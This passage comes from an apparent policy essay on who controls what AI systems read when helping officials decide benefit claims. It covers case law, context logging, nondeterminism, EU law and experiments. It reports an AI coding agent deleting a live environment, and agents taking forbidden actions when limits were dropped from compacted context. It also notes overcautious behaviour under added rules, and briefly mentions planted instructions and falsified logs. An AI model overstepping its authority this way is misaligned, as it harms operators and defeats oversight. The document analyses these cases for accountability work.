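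Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, failures to appear are easy to count, but a comparison based on them would treat a judge's decision as a mistake if she released a slightly riskier defendant so that he could keep his job. The objection applies less directly to a language model, which can read a physiotherapist's letter as easily as a test result. But the agency still has to measure the quality of the summaries, and it may choose something easy to count, such as how often officials accept them. Solove and Matsumi also say that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so adding a human reviewer may not account for what the data left out.

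### Delegation

Officials relied on other people to select evidence for them long before they had software. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the US Supreme Court considered an order by the Secretary of Agriculture that set maximum charges for livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents complained that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence. The Court said that "the one who decides must hear", but it interpreted "hear" broadly enough to let subordinates take, sift and analyse the evidence, provided that the person who made the decision considered it. If an examiner may sift thousands of pages for a cabinet member, it is hard to see why software should not be allowed to condense several hundred for a benefits official.

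Volokh builds on the same practice of delegation. Staff attorneys already draft opinions for judges, so he would start with an AI that drafts as the judge instructs and move on to one that proposes the result. If judges regularly found its drafts persuasive enough to adopt, he would let it decide cases itself. But a high adoption rate could mean either that the drafts are excellent or that judges have stopped checking them.

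The High Court of Australia showed the limits of delegation in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A land commissioner had recommended that the minister grant land in the Northern Territory for the benefit of its traditional Aboriginal owners. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had found uranium there. It told earlier ministers that the commissioner's report was misleading about how much the grant would harm it, partly because the company had been vague with the commissioner about the deposit's location. A later minister approved the grant, but his department's brief to him had not mentioned the company's objection. The High Court upheld a ruling that his decision was invalid, because the statute required him to consider the harm to the company using the most up-to-date information available.

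Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read everything and may rely on a summary that leaves out insignificant facts. But if the summary omits a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, he has not considered it, and his decision is unlawful.

This closely resembles the case of the missing letter. The official's ignorance may excuse her from blame, as it seemed to excuse Herbert, the HR executive who trusted a biased hiring system. In *Peko-Wallsend*, though, the minister's ignorance made the decision invalid. The ruling does not bind an American agency, and it covers only matters that a statute requires the decision-maker to consider. The court also did not require the minister to choose his own papers, and a fuller brief would have satisfied it, whoever wrote it. The case therefore supports a duty to give the decision-maker the material facts, which an agency could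 meet through control by rule.

It may be hard to prove that an agency has broken such a duty. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the Court said nobody should have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record or consulted his subordinates. Peko-Wallsend could win without questioning the minister because it could compare his written brief with what the company had sent. If the agency keeps neither the summary nor a list of what the model received, the woman has nothing to compare with her file.

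### Responsibility without control

A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she did nothing to encourage, and an employer may be liable for a delivery driver's carelessness. If people can owe compensation for harm they did not direct, an agency can presumably owe it for harm caused by a summary whose contents no one at the agency chose.

Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a similar proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, modelled on medieval English animal law. They classify AI systems by risk and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them. They compare a low-risk chatbot with a clear owner to a Pomeranian, and a system that helps prioritise emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner who can be liable. Risky agents that nobody owns are like wolves, and industry-funded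 insurance or a government fund might compensate their victims. A system that summarises disability claims would probably count as a pit bull, and the woman could easily identify its owner.

Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, doubt that AI agents ever act truly without human direction. They argue that when an agent deletes a live system, one person has defined its permissions, another has designed its training and another has authorised its use. The same reasoning applies to context, since somebody allowed the agent to search some sources and not others.

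Medsker and Virmani recommend tracing failures to human choices, but their own examples suggest that this may settle little. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro responded to a defect by deleting and rebuilding a live environment, causing a 13-hour outage. Amazon blamed user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. That explanation traces the failure to a human choice, but Medsker and Virmani think Amazon ignored a design fault and blamed someone who could not have interrupted the agent. Every agent depends on human choices, usually by several people, and someone still has to decide which of them should answer for a failure.

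They are equally wary of human review, which they think often serves to shield an organisation from liability. They say genuine oversight requires that the reviewer have time to evaluate a proposed action and the power to stop it, built into the software. She also needs to know why the agent proposes the action, whether it can be reversed and what data the agent accessed. On this account, oversight requires knowing the context but not controlling it. The official who received two pages and no list of sources was not exercising oversight in their sense.

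Liability can work well without any of this. Medsker and Virmani describe *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and awarded the passenger C$812. He did not need to know what was in the chatbot's context, because he could show what it had told him and what that had cost him. The disability claimant also wants money, but she must first show that the refusal was wrong, which requires knowing what it was based on. Compensation comes after someone has established an error, and people often do that by demanding reasons.

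Even when an AI system has a clear owner, that owner may never have to answer for its decisions. New York City's MyCity chatbot told businesses that they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and Harvard Magazine reports that the city never had to answer for the bad advice in court. Medsker and Virmani say that the conditions that helped Moffatt, such as a discrete harm and a single line of causation, rarely occur together.

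Liability gives the owner a reason to take care and leaves it free to find the cheapest way. If the agency had to pay for every wrongful refusal, it might improve its retrieval rules without a law requiring it to. But taxpayers would fund the payments, and the agency might decide that paying the few claimants who prove an error costs less than preventing every error. Those claimants would get money, and possibly somebody to blame, but no explanation of why the letter did not count. Medsker and Virmani do not rely on liability alone. They also want the data an agent accesses to be logged while it works, because an explanation produced afterwards may be invented.

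## The view that a record of the context can replace control over it

Peko-Wallsend did not control what went into the minister's brief, but it could show a court what the brief had left out. The middle view extends this to AI. Software, a vendor or the model itself may choose the context, as long as people can later see what it contained, test whether it affected the decision, and challenge that decision. The woman with the back injury would get a list of the documents the model received, notice that the physiotherapist's letter was missing, and ask for a new decision.

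*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) gives the fullest academic version of this view. It borrows from English administrative law, in which judges mostly review whether an official reached a decision properly, for instance by considering everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, rather than whether the decision was right. A court can check much of this from a system's input data and output, without understanding the model. The paper proposes recording the whole process, from the decision to buy the system to later audits, so a context record is only one part of the proposal.

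The record has to exist before anyone knows they will need it. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) notes that people can usually explain a decision afterwards without having planned to, whereas an AI system keeps nothing unless its designers arranged for it. The paper recommends storing the data from each decision so that others can reconstruct and probe the decision. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI memory systems, if the software has not recorded which items led to an action, an auditor can only guess.

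### What the record has to contain

A list of what the model received would show that the letter was missing but not why. The software may never have searched for the letter, or it may have found it and ranked it too low. A usable record therefore also covers how the software selected what the model received.

| Item in the record | What the woman's lawyer could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Search queries | Whether the software looked for physiotherapy records at all |
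| Sources found, including rejected ones | Whether it found the letter and left it out |
| Instructions, including the system prompt | What the agency or vendor told the model to treat as irrelevant |
| Intermediate summaries | Whether the letter dropped out when software condensed earlier material |
| Exact model version and settings | Which system an expert would have to run again |
| The person who acted, and when | Who read the summary, and whether she opened the file as well |

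The record needs more than the model's name, because a vendor can change the model and keep the name. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide for people who test models, recommends recording a fixed revision and a hash of the prompt template (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that for agents, the record also has to show what was available at each step. For example, a document that an agent found at step 30 cannot have influenced what it did at step 12.

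Keeping all of this in one folder may not help much. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) describes a test on 44 records of AI agents developing financial strategies. When the files were organised by stage and linked to each other, a language model acting as auditor found all the evidence it was asked for, and all 44 decisions could be replayed. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43 per cent of the evidence, and none of the decisions could be replayed. The system's designers ran this test themselves, in a different field, but a claimant's lawyer would presumably have similar trouble with several hundred loose files.

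A well-organised record can still lack useful information. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, proposes that a reader should be able to use a record to explain a decision, see its limits, work through it again and challenge it. Brandes examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave their reasons for restricting content, as EU law requires. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked, but the result suggests that organisations can respond to a duty to give reasons by filling in a form.

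### Running the case again

The woman first has to obtain the record, and courts have differed on how much an affected person may see. A Dutch court ruled in 2017 that the government must disclose the choices and data behind its nitrogen software. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence even though the defendant could not examine a proprietary risk score.

Once she has the record, she or an expert checks it against her papers and finds that the letter is missing. Someone then runs the model on the recorded context to see whether it produces roughly the summary the official read. If it doesn't, the record is incomplete or the model has changed, and any later comparison will be unreliable.

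Next, someone adds the letter and runs the model again, leaving everything else alone. One run of each kind proves little, because the summaries may differ by chance. If C is the original context and d the letter, the quantity of interest is:

Effect of d = P(summary supports refusal | C + d) − P(summary supports refusal | C)

Suppose 27 of 30 summaries written without the letter say she can do desk work, but 6 of 30 written with it do. The estimated effect of including the letter is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so omitting it had a large effect on the summary.

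Even if adding the letter changes the summary, its absence may not have affected the refusal, which a person made. An official, preferably one who did not make the first decision, has to read the new summary and decide again. If adding the letter changes nothing, the result is harder to interpret, because the letter may be unimportant or the model may have ignored it. Somebody has to read the letter to find out which.

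Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed this sort of test for simpler systems. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, an investigator changes only the applicant's race and compares the outcomes, and the lender need not reveal how its model works. The test is harder to run when the change is a letter added to a language model's context. If the context is already full, the letter may push something else out. If the model is an agent, reading the letter may also lead it to run different searches. The investigator can feed it the old search results, which isolates the effect of the letter, or let it search again, which is closer to what would have happened. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that can replay a run with the old results, but its tool for altering a recorded run is still labeled experimental.

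This procedure still gives people some control over the context, because a right to read the record is of little use to the woman unless someone can add the letter and order a new run.

### Why identical runs differ

Chat products usually choose each token (a word or part of one) partly at random. Engineers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. Even without this randomness, the output often isn't repeatable, as measurements from September 2025 in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* show.

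The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause is how servers do arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can come out slightly different from a + (b + c). A server handles several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two possible next words are almost tied, the rounding can determine which one appears. So the woman's summary might depend a little on how busy the server was that morning.

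When the researchers made the order of addition independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the method was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, which an agency might accept for decisions that people can appeal. But to repeat a decision exactly, the agency would have to use the slower method for the original decision too, and keep the same hardware and software.

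The count of eighty different answers overstates the problem because the experiment counted differences in wording, not in substance. Nobody would appeal a decision because one run said "Queens" and another said "New York City". *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a result can be traced without repeating the run identically, provided that the record shows the input, the checks and why people or software accepted the result. That works well if the woman wants to know what happened, but variation between runs matters if she wants to know what would have happened with the letter. Repeated runs can deal with most of that variation.

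They do not help when the model no longer exists. Vendors change and retire models, so *NovaFabric* treats rerunning a prompt a month later as "a new experiment". A rerun for an appeal a year later might show only that a newer model would have noticed the letter. The agency could require the vendor to keep the old version until the time for appeals has passed, or use an open model and keep its own copy.

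In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) thinks researchers who write code with AI should keep their tests and a record of their decisions, but need not keep every conversation with the model. Her reasoning works for code because anyone can test the finished program, however it was written. No comparable test can show whether a claimant could hold a job last March, so the agency has more reason to keep the material it started from.

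### Gaps, private data and length

A record can be false or incomplete, and a reader may be unable to tell. Brandes built automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record passed all of them. He also cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues who adjusted or falsified records. Most systems offer little protection against later changes to records. *Auditable Agents* (2026) found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

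A tamper-proof log can prove that nobody has changed its entries, but not that the software recorded everything. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories, one in which the agent did only what its log shows and one in which it also did something it didn't log. The log is the same in both, so no check based only on the log can tell them apart. Zhao cites an experiment in which a chain of hashes over an agent system's own log caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system caught all 28.

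Zhao proposes a second record that the audited party does not write. Disability claims may already have one, since the hospital network could keep a list of what it sent. If the hospital sent 41 documents and the agency's record shows 40, an auditor can find the missing one without trusting the agency. Comparing the records would not reveal a document the hospital never sent, so the woman would have to point out that omission herself.

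A full record also holds a lot of private information. She is entitled to see her own medical file, but the context may include notes on similar claims by other people. An agency can redact these notes, but a rerun on the redacted version would no longer use the original context. Cobbe and colleagues warn that recording everything raises concerns about surveillance, and that too much information can make a decision harder to understand. An organisation may even overwhelm people with documents on purpose.

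They therefore want records to be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever needs them. These aims conflict. An expert who wants to rerun the case needs every instruction and search result, which might fill thousands of pages if the agent took 50 steps. The claimant could probably work from a one-page list of documents. She could ask another AI system to read the full record for her, but that system would have its own context, chosen by its own software.

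### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties to keep records and a limited duty about what goes into the system. Its main requirements cover "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to benefits. If the woman lived in the EU, five provisions would matter to her.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For most systems it does not list what the log must contain, and Zhao notes that it does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards on logging were still unfinished in September 2026. Article 14 requires that a system's overseers be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when checking it would reveal an error.

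Article 26(6) requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. An appeal can take longer than six months. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the "main elements of the decision taken", but the explanation need not list what the model received.

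Article 26(4) comes closest to addressing control. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, it requires deployers to ensure that input data is relevant and sufficiently representative, but only "to the extent the deployer exercises control over the input data". The definition of input data in SpringLex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* includes data that a system acquires directly, so it seems to cover records that software retrieves. An agency that wrote its own retrieval rules would have to make sure they brought in relevant evidence, but one that left retrieval to the vendor could argue that it had no control and therefore no duty. The provision is fair to deployers who cannot change a product, but it also rewards an agency for giving up control. The Act places separate duties on vendors, but a vendor will know nothing about the woman's letter.

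Most of this does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties in Articles 12, 14 and 26 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring some older systems into compliance (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

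It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 before December 2027. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those postponed. The Act also exempts some systems that only prepare material for a human assessment, and a vendor could argue that a tool for summarising files is one of them.

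The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. On a narrow reading, Article 22 would not help the woman, because an official signed the refusal.

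In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice took a broader view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman, and a lender then refused her a loan. The agency argued that it had only supplied a number and the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender would make the decision without the relevant information, which the agency would hold but not have to explain. The official and the vendor divide knowledge and responsibility in much the same way. However, it is uncertain whether a court would extend the ruling to a two-page summary, which is not a score.

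If it did, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) would entitle the woman to something close to a rerun. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In February 2025 the court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be a sufficient explanation, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the company's. Applied to a language model, the ruling might entitle a claimant to learn what the summary would have looked like with the letter, even if she never saw the system prompt.

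### Too late, and at whose expense

A record can't help the woman until someone reads it, and by then she may have gone months without money. Some harms also don't show up in a list of sources. Stanford Law School's *Context Stewardship* describes an assistant that has permission to read someone's calendar, email and customer records, and infers from the combination that the person has a health condition. The record would show that every source was authorised, but nobody authorised the inference. The essay recommends deciding in advance what a system may infer from combined sources, which is a form of control by rule.

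Defenders of records can reply that people should see the records earlier. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), which is mainly about decisions at AI laboratories, proposes recording each decision and any challenge to it before anyone acts. The disability agency could send the claimant a list of the documents it had used and give her two weeks to respond. This would probably have saved the woman with the back injury, but it would also delay everyone else's claim by two weeks. It would give claimants a say in the context before the decision, which is most of what a moderate supporter of human control wants.

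Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a record alone provides answerability but not accountability. "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration," they write.

The other objection is that a record can leave the checking to the person affected. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that explaining an algorithm's decisions to the people affected can give them a false sense of control, which designers can use to shift responsibility onto them. The paper studies explanations generated after a decision, not context records, but the danger is similar. An agency that had sent the woman 400 pages could say she had had her chance to spot the missing letter. But she might be ill and have no lawyer, and she had no part in choosing the software.

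This is a strong objection to making claimants the only auditors, but other people can read the records too. Cobbe and colleagues also worry about burdening people with explanations, and intend their records largely for regulators, courts and the organisations themselves. Lima and colleagues build on that framework in their recommendations. An auditor could compare the hospital's list with the agency's for thousands of claims, including those of people who never appealed.

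The claimant would still have to supply what only she knows, but the law could decide who loses when the record is missing. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that courts sometimes draw inferences against a party that could have produced information and did not. If a benefits tribunal did the same, an agency that could not show what its model had received would have to reconsider the claim on the full file. The claimant would not have to prove that the letter was left out.

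## How control over context passes from people to software, and what that does to results

The right to add the physiotherapist's letter and run the summary again matters little if the letter wouldn't change the summary. Experiments give good evidence that context changes what a model does, sometimes drastically. The evidence that people choose context better than software does is mixed, and it differs between writing general guidance and picking documents.

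### One file, stage by stage

Suppose the disability agency gives the woman's file to an AI agent. The context contains instructions before the official types anything. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) describes these instructions as a stack. The company that trained the model sets rules that nobody further down can override, the vendor or agency adds its own, and the user's standing preferences have the lowest priority. These parties cannot fully see what the others wrote, and most model providers keep their system prompts confidential.

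Publishing the prompts would help less than one might expect. Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about whether prompts like these reliably do what their writers intend. If the vendor's prompt tells the model to prefer "objective findings", the model probably gives the physiotherapist's letter less weight, but nobody could tell how much less from the wording alone.

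Retrieval comes next, and it depends on work done before anyone asks a question. Software cuts the records into short passages and indexes them. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length, which can split a thought in half, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. One passage might say that the woman is in severe pain after twenty minutes, and the next that this happens when she sits at a desk. Neither would be a good match for a search about desk work. A keyword search also misses passages that use different words for the same thing, so a query about "sedentary capacity" could miss a letter about sitting. Searching by meaning can find these passages but is less reliable for names and codes, so many systems do both.

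The search might return fifty passages, of which a ranking program keeps twenty. Another program may then cut sentences from those. If the letter ranks twenty-first, the model never receives it. The agency could raise the limit, but models do not use all parts of a long input equally well. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (Bousetouane, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that models can do worse when the relevant information is in the middle. Newer models may cope better, but somebody's software still determines the order of the documents.

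Memory carries over notes from earlier work. On Monday the agent might note "claimant can do desk work", based on a form the claimant's employer filled in before her injury. On Thursday the note is loaded back into the context without the form, and nothing there shows the model that the note is out of date. Finally, when the context fills up, compaction replaces the earlier material with a summary.

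| Stage | What goes in | What may drop out | Who decides | What the official sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Rules about the task and what is relevant | Whatever the rules tell the model to ignore | Model provider, vendor and agency | Usually nothing |
| Retrieval | Passages that match the query | Passages with other wording or an unlucky cut | Whoever built the index and the search | Perhaps a list of sources |
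| Ranking and pruning | The highest-ranked passages | Everything below the limit | Software, within a limit that an engineer set | Rarely what it rejected |
| Follow-up searches | Results of queries that the model writes | Anything it never looks for | The model | The queries, if the product shows them |
| Stored memory | Notes from earlier sessions | The documents behind the notes | The model or the harness | The notes, if the product shows them |
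| Compaction | A summary of the work so far | Details, conditions and prohibitions | The model or the harness | Usually only the final answer |

The official makes none of these choices. Other people made several of them, including the engineer who set the limit at twenty, but that engineer has never heard of the woman. Outsiders can also influence the context by planting instructions in a document to steer the model.

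### When the model runs its own searches

In a fixed search, an engineer sets the sequence of steps before the claim arrives. Even a search with several rounds follows a rule that somebody wrote. Tang and colleagues call retrieval agentic when the model controls the sequence as it works, choosing whether to search at all, what to search for, which source to use and when to stop.

This could help the woman. Suppose the surgeon's note mentions a referral to physiotherapy. A fixed search for "back injury" runs only once, so it will miss the letter if it ranks it too low, whereas an agent that has read the note can search for the physiotherapist by name. But the agent might also read a scan that shows little damage and write the summary without searching further, and those two pages would not show that it had stopped there.

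Mistakes of this kind are hard to find afterwards. Tang and colleagues make this point about software that decides, before any search, whether to retrieve material and how to word the query. A bad choice weakens the answer "with no trace of where it was lost", and the only way to discover the mistake is to try the option the software did not choose. A context record listing the agent's queries would mainly help a reader who already knew about the physiotherapist.

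Developers also increasingly train models to search instead of writing search rules by hand. If training rewards only a correct final answer, the reward doesn't indicate which searches were useful. The model might then learn to stop early, because an extra search would change nothing on most files. Stopping early is efficient on average, but it is bad for claimants whose files contain unexpected information.

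Agents are therefore harder to control by rule. When software runs a fixed search, the agency can publish the whole procedure, such as which collections the software searches and how many passages it keeps, and a claimant can object to it. When an agent chooses its own searches, the agency can publish only limits and minimum requirements, such as that the agent must always look for letters from treating clinicians. Tang and colleagues think fixed sequences may be cheaper and more reliable for simple queries, and that agents are useful when nobody can specify the path in advance. Disability files involve both situations, because the agency knows it will want the clinicians' letters but not what those letters will refer to.

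### Changing only the context

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what individual passages do for a model. They define the usefulness of a passage d to a model L on a question q as the difference it makes to accuracy:

u(d; L, q) = Acc(L(q, d)) − Acc(L(q, ∅))

This is much like running the claim with and without the letter, except that the researchers knew the right answers. They tested four fairly small open models on short factual questions. The table shows the percentage that the largest model, Qwen3-32B, answered correctly in each of three question sets.

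| What the model received | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | MS MARCO-FQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 34.5 | 71.3 | 20.8 |
| The top 20 search results | 64.1 | 90.4 | 47.6 |
| Passages that people had marked as evidence | 73.6 | 91.4 | 70.7 |
| The search results and the human-marked passages | 67.4 | 91.6 | 49.3 |
| Passages that had each corrected this model's answer in a test | 82.2 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

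Missing evidence lowered the model's scores the most, but irrelevant material lowered them too. Adding the search results to the human-marked passages reduced the score by 6 points on one set of questions and 21 on another, although the model still had all the evidence it had before. On TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most questions without the passages, adding the search results made almost no difference. A larger model might be less affected, but these results are a reason to doubt that an agency can solve the problem by putting the whole file in the context.

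The instructions in a context affect results, as well as the evidence. Bousetouane tested agents for customer support, healthcare claims and contract drafting, built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. He kept the model fixed in each setting and gave it one of three contexts. The poor context had a vague role and little supporting material, the structured one had clear instructions and relevant documents, and the "hardened" one added rules about refusing, escalating and asking for confirmation. Across 300 conversations of 25 turns each, the average score rose from 3.15 out of 10 with the poor context to 5.49 with the structured one, and critical failures fell from 4.11 to 1.33 per conversation.

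With the extra rules, the score fell to 5.16 and critical failures rose to 1.56. Bousetouane suggests that the rules made the agents too cautious. The drop is small and may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that an agency can keep improving results by adding rules. The whole study also needs to be treated carefully, because a company that develops the evaluation software supported it and AI models graded both the contexts and the behaviour. The poor context was also worse in many respects, so we cannot tell from the experiment which improvement mattered.

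Compaction offers a cleaner test, because researchers can remove one kind of information and leave the rest. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in 1,800 simulated runs with five models and 16 kinds of office and technical work. In one task, an agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software but wait for a manager's approval before restoring it. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the agent's context still contained the limits on its authority, and whether the software made a forbidden action possible. The agent could always finish the task in a permitted way.

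In the main experiment, agents that could take a forbidden action did so in 9 per cent of runs when the limits were in their context, and in 55 per cent when they were not. Urgency had a much smaller effect. The researchers then compared three versions of the context on four tasks, with 100 runs of each. Agents never broke the limits when they had the full history or a compacted history that kept the limits. When the compacted history omitted the limits, 87 per cent of runs ended in a violation.

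So shortening the context did no harm in this experiment as long as the sentences stating the limits survived. The figure of 87 per cent is near the top of the range because the researchers chose the four tasks with the highest violation rates out of ten. They also removed the limits on purpose, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary compaction software loses them. They give a plausible reason why it might, which is that a summary of progress naturally covers what the agent has done and still has to do, and can read well without listing what it must not do. At the disability agency, the missing sentence might be "do not treat a gap in treatment as evidence of recovery".

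*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) tested the effect of rewriting instructions rather than deliberately deleting them. A small model attempted 40 tasks with different versions of the same guidance. It succeeded in 42.5 per cent of runs with the original text, 44.2 per cent with a version shortened by a program, 29.2 per cent with a structured rewrite and 26.7 per cent with no guidance. The structured rewrite had apparently lost most of what made the guidance useful, but the shortened version did as well as the original. The margins of error are wide enough that the ranking could change in a larger study.

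A model's behaviour can also depend on how serious a case sounds. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026), in *CONTEXTADAPT*, gave 12 models dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. In one experiment, they wrote high-stakes and low-stakes versions of the same dilemma, with the professional rule requiring the same action in both. The models' recommendations matched the rule 93.7 per cent of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4 per cent when they were low.

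Some results changed far more than the average. When a doctor had to decide whether to tell a patient something, Llama 3.1 70B followed the duty of honesty every time if the consequences were serious, but only 8.8 per cent of the time if they were minor. Gemma 3 27B's adherence to medical confidentiality fell from 92.5 per cent at low stakes to 30 per cent at high stakes. In both cases, greater severity seems to have made the model more willing to disclose. Whoever writes the context may therefore influence the model just by describing the woman's injury as "mild" or "disabling".

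Telling a model that it was only an adviser made almost no difference. Its recommendations matched the rule 88.1 per cent of the time, against 89.0 per cent when it was the decision-maker. This is relevant to the exception that Reed and colleagues make for systems that only analyse and present information, since the models in this experiment were not noticeably more or less careful as advisers.

In their main experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that models recommended the appropriate action 95.9 per cent of the time but used the correct professional framework in only 46.1 per cent of answers. An official who adopted such a recommendation would often be right but lack the reason her profession expects. But AI judges graded the answers and disagreed considerably about which ones used the correct framework. No doctor, lawyer or other professional checked the scenarios.

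### Do people write better guidance?

Developers often give agents "skills", folders of instructions, examples and reference material that an agent can open when a task requires them. A skill for the disability agency might explain how to assess how long someone can sit. Either a person or a model can write a skill, so skills allow a fairly direct comparison between human and machine authorship of part of the context.

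*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills that human experts had curated. Automatic tests marked the results. The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and every combination improved. With three combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before starting. Those agents did 8.1 to 11.5 points worse than agents with no skills. Some never opened the skills they had written, some used up effort they needed for the task, and others followed their own confident mistakes.

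The benchmark may make human-written skills look better than they are, because its organisers rejected tasks on which the conditions showed no measurable difference. Other studies had similar results, though. In *SkillLearnBench* (2026), agents scored 74.5 with human-written skills and 31.1 with skills from the best of four automatic methods. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) reports no significant benefit from model-written skills on 56 data-science tasks, and a control text of the same length did about as well as those skills.

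Two studies contradict them. In *OpenSkill* (2026), skills produced by an automatic method came within three points of human-written ones overall. On software tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the automatic skills had a pass rate of 59.9 per cent, against 38.8 per cent for the human-written ones. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), accuracy was 74.9 per cent without skills, 81.2 per cent with human-written skills and 85.2 per cent with skills the agent created itself.

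The results probably disagree partly because some methods let the model improve its first draft. Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026) found in *SkillAxe* that model-written skills had no measurable benefit at first, but that a procedure for diagnosing and revising them closed 47 to 67 per cent of the gap with human authors. Revision cannot be the whole explanation, because the best automatic method in *SkillLearnBench* also used feedback and still fell far short. The kind of test may matter too. Some of the advantage of the skills in *MUSE-Autoskill* may come from including the file conventions that the automatic checker requires, and a disability agency has no such checker.

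Where humans have an advantage, it comes from writing guidance in advance. Li and colleagues required every skill to cover a class of problems and did not allow it to contain the solution to a particular one. That is close to control by rule, so it provides little evidence about an official who picks pages from one woman's file. Skills with no more than three modules did better than larger bundles, which suggests that rule-writers should be selective. Results also depended on the vendor's software. With the same skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2 per cent of tasks in one harness and 53.1 per cent in another.

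Accuracy is one reason to prefer human authors, and accountability is another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, says that many commercial systems rely on human-written skills because these skills are easier to validate and to assign accountability for. An agency might reasonably accept slightly worse guidance if a named person could defend it. But the survey adds that human authorship scales poorly, which would be a problem for an agency with thousands of kinds of claim.

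### Do people pick better documents?

The comparison changes when the task is to choose evidence. For the last row of the table from Zhang and colleagues, the researchers found passages by testing which ones led the model to the known answer. Machine selection seems to beat human selection there on all three sets of questions, but no agency could select pages that way, because it would have to know the correct decision first. When the models picked passages without knowing the answers, the results were not optimal, and a model did best with passages that a stronger model had picked.

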